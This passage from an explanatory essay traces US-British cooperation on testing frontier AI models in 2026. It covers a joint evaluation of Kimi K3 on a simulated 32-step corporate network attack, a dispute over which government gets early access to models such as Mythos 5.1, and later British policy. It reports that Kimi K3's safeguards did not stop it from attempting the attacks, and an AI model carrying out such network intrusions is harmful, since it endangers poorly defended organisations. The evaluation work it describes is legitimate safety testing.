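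The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so the institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying in either test.

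This evaluation was more fully joint than those of 2024, because the institutes reported a single set of findings under both names instead of separate American and British scores on different tests. They also tested a publicly accessible model, as the memorandum had proposed. On this evidence, the two institutes had made real progress towards a shared approach by the summer of 2026. There is little public evidence about staff exchanges, which they had only promised to explore.

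However, cooperation on Kimi K3 was politically easy because the model was Chinese, Moonshot had already released it, and both governments wanted to know how dangerous it was. Cooperation on an unreleased American model is harder because someone has to decide which government gets access first.

### Who sees American models first

That question came up in May 2026, when Trump was preparing his order on voluntary early access to new models. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that a tech industry source wondered whether giving the US government a model early would stop companies from sharing it with allies that wanted to run their own safety tests. The shorter access period in the order Trump signed in June limits the delay, but the order does not settle whether an ally may test a model at the same time.

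By July, the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to the British institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

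The reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. Asked why the United States should go first, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

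The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in software that the US government uses, officials will want to fix them before more people have access to the model. But a British testing team is small and fairly trustworthy, and its experience might have helped the Americans find the flaws faster. The claim about established policy is also hard to reconcile with Kelly's report that the institute had never been left out before, unless American testers had always gone first and finished in time.

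On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request, and that American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, so the actual gap was over a month.

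This episode is poor evidence of what Biden's officials wanted in 2023, because by the time it happened different people were in charge and models had become far better at hacking. But it does show that Britain's position had always been weak. Sunak's claim to lead on testing had depended on voluntary access, and a request from Washington was enough to interrupt that access.

If Biden's administration had been determined to stop Britain from becoming the centre of AI testing, it could have asked the companies to withhold their models, as Trump's later did. There is no public sign that it tried. Instead it set up a much smaller institute and tested models alongside the British one. This is some evidence against the idea that Washington saw Sunak's institute as a rival to be contained, although the Americans had less reason to worry about early access because the models were less dangerous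 then.

Britain still wants to lead on AI safety. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and his government's Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier AI testing and cyber defence. Loss of control, which Sunak had described as an unlikely extreme, was now at the centre of the British case. But like Sunak, Burnham had to ask the companies to cooperate with government testers.
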